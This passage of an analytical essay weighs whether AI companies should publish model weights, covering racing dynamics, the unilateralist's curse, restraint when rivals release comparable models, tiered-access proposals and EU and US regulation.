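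Bostrom worried that openness about code and research helps followers keep up with the leader. A leader with a small lead may lose it by taking any precaution that causes delay or limits performance. But he thought that sharing safety methods and being open about goals were probably good in both the short and long term. He also recognised that openness could reduce the danger Zuckerberg described in 2026, that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI.

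Bostrom had worked out the problem of small leads more formally with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability x and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

x − s

wins the race, and the world avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's s. Suppose the second team takes no care at all. A leader who is 0.6 ahead in capability can choose a level of care just below 0.6 and still win. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, it can afford only about 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from about 40% to about 80%.

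An open release can shrink the lead because followers can build on the weights or distil from them. A company that publishes has no reason to include this effect in H, since most of the harm falls on others. Bostrom's argument implies that even a company that honestly counts the misuse of its own model will publish too readily. The argument applies most strongly to models near the frontier. OpenAI's closest competitors could learn little from gpt-oss, and a company that publishes a model below the best open one hardly changes anybody's lead.

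### The case for restraint despite rivals

Delay can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month gap in hacking ability suggests roughly how much time.

This argument applies only to a company whose model is better than any open one. Once a comparable open model exists, holding back gains no more time, so restraint is more useful before a rival's release than after it. Supporters of open weights also reply that some defenders need a model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026. As a partial answer, Meta's 2026 framework says the company will consider giving early access to defenders such as major software companies and widely used open-source projects.

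A more lasting argument is that equal benchmark scores do not mean equal danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025; preprint posted February 2026) compares two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published R1-0528 with few restrictions, although the model scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks.

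They took this to mean that one company can withhold a model on safety grounds while another publishes one that is at least as capable. But they conceded that the benchmarks did not exactly match Anthropic's unpublished measures of risk. This weakens the comparison considerably, because a model can be excellent at mathematics but poor at correcting a laboratory procedure. OpenAI had better reason to call rivals' models comparable to gpt-oss, because it ran biology tests on those models.

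Lambert's observation about adoption also applies to misuse. If a Western model attracts many more users than an equally good Chinese one, it probably also reaches some people who would misuse it but would not have bothered with the Chinese one. The counterargument is that a determined attacker will pick the best model available, wherever it was made. A second, equally good model adds little for that person, so most of the extra harm would come from less committed people.

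The third argument is that norms can spread, as companies have copied one another's safety rules. In February 2025 Meta listed four criteria for the risks it would track. Two months later OpenAI adopted a similar list of five and credited Meta's framework in a footnote. It also credited Anthropic for the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test how dangerous it could become, and Meta's 2026 framework requires much the same test for any model whose weights it might publish.

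Özcan and colleagues had hoped that OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss for more testing would set a precedent, but the next releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba did not follow it. DeepSeek did report detailed safety results for R1 in September 2025, but eight months after it published the weights. So far, companies have copied testing methods much more readily than decisions to withhold a model.

Restraint is also a fragile norm because one exception can undo it. Suppose ten companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is

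0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Even if each company is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them hold back is only about 90%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for everybody. The calculation slightly understates how well norms work, because companies that share a norm do not decide independently. If they all trust the same tests, they are more likely to hold back together. A company that holds back can still delay the first release, even if it cannot prevent one.

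### A tiered alternative

*Beyond the Binary* proposes options between fully releasing a model and withholding it. Developers would still publish the weights of most models, as they do now. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, they would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security they had checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work like this. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use it but not copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

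The proposal adds a third option, limited access. With no rival release, full publication scored 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 and holding back scored zero. Limited access might score 2 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 (again, the numbers are only illustrative). The company would gain fewer users than with full publication, but lose less revenue and add much less harm.

If a rival openly released a comparable model, full publication would now score +1. Limited access would probably be worth less, because researchers could download the rival's model without filling in a form. A company that had chosen limited access voluntarily would have a reason to abandon it. Limited access can also end in a leak, as it did with Meta's first Llama.

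Özcan and colleagues therefore wanted standards that do not depend on each developer's judgement. They suggested that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests, with help from experts in fields such as biology, and coordinate them across countries. They also wanted more research into models that resist tampering and into unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Both methods are at an early stage, and users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it.

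The European Union's AI Act already makes a legal distinction of this kind. It exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are frontier models, Constantin noted in September. The American testing framework reported in August 2026, by contrast, would have exempted open models entirely. Under the European rules, developers still decide whether to publish a model's weights, but they must assess and document the risks of a frontier model even after a rival's release.
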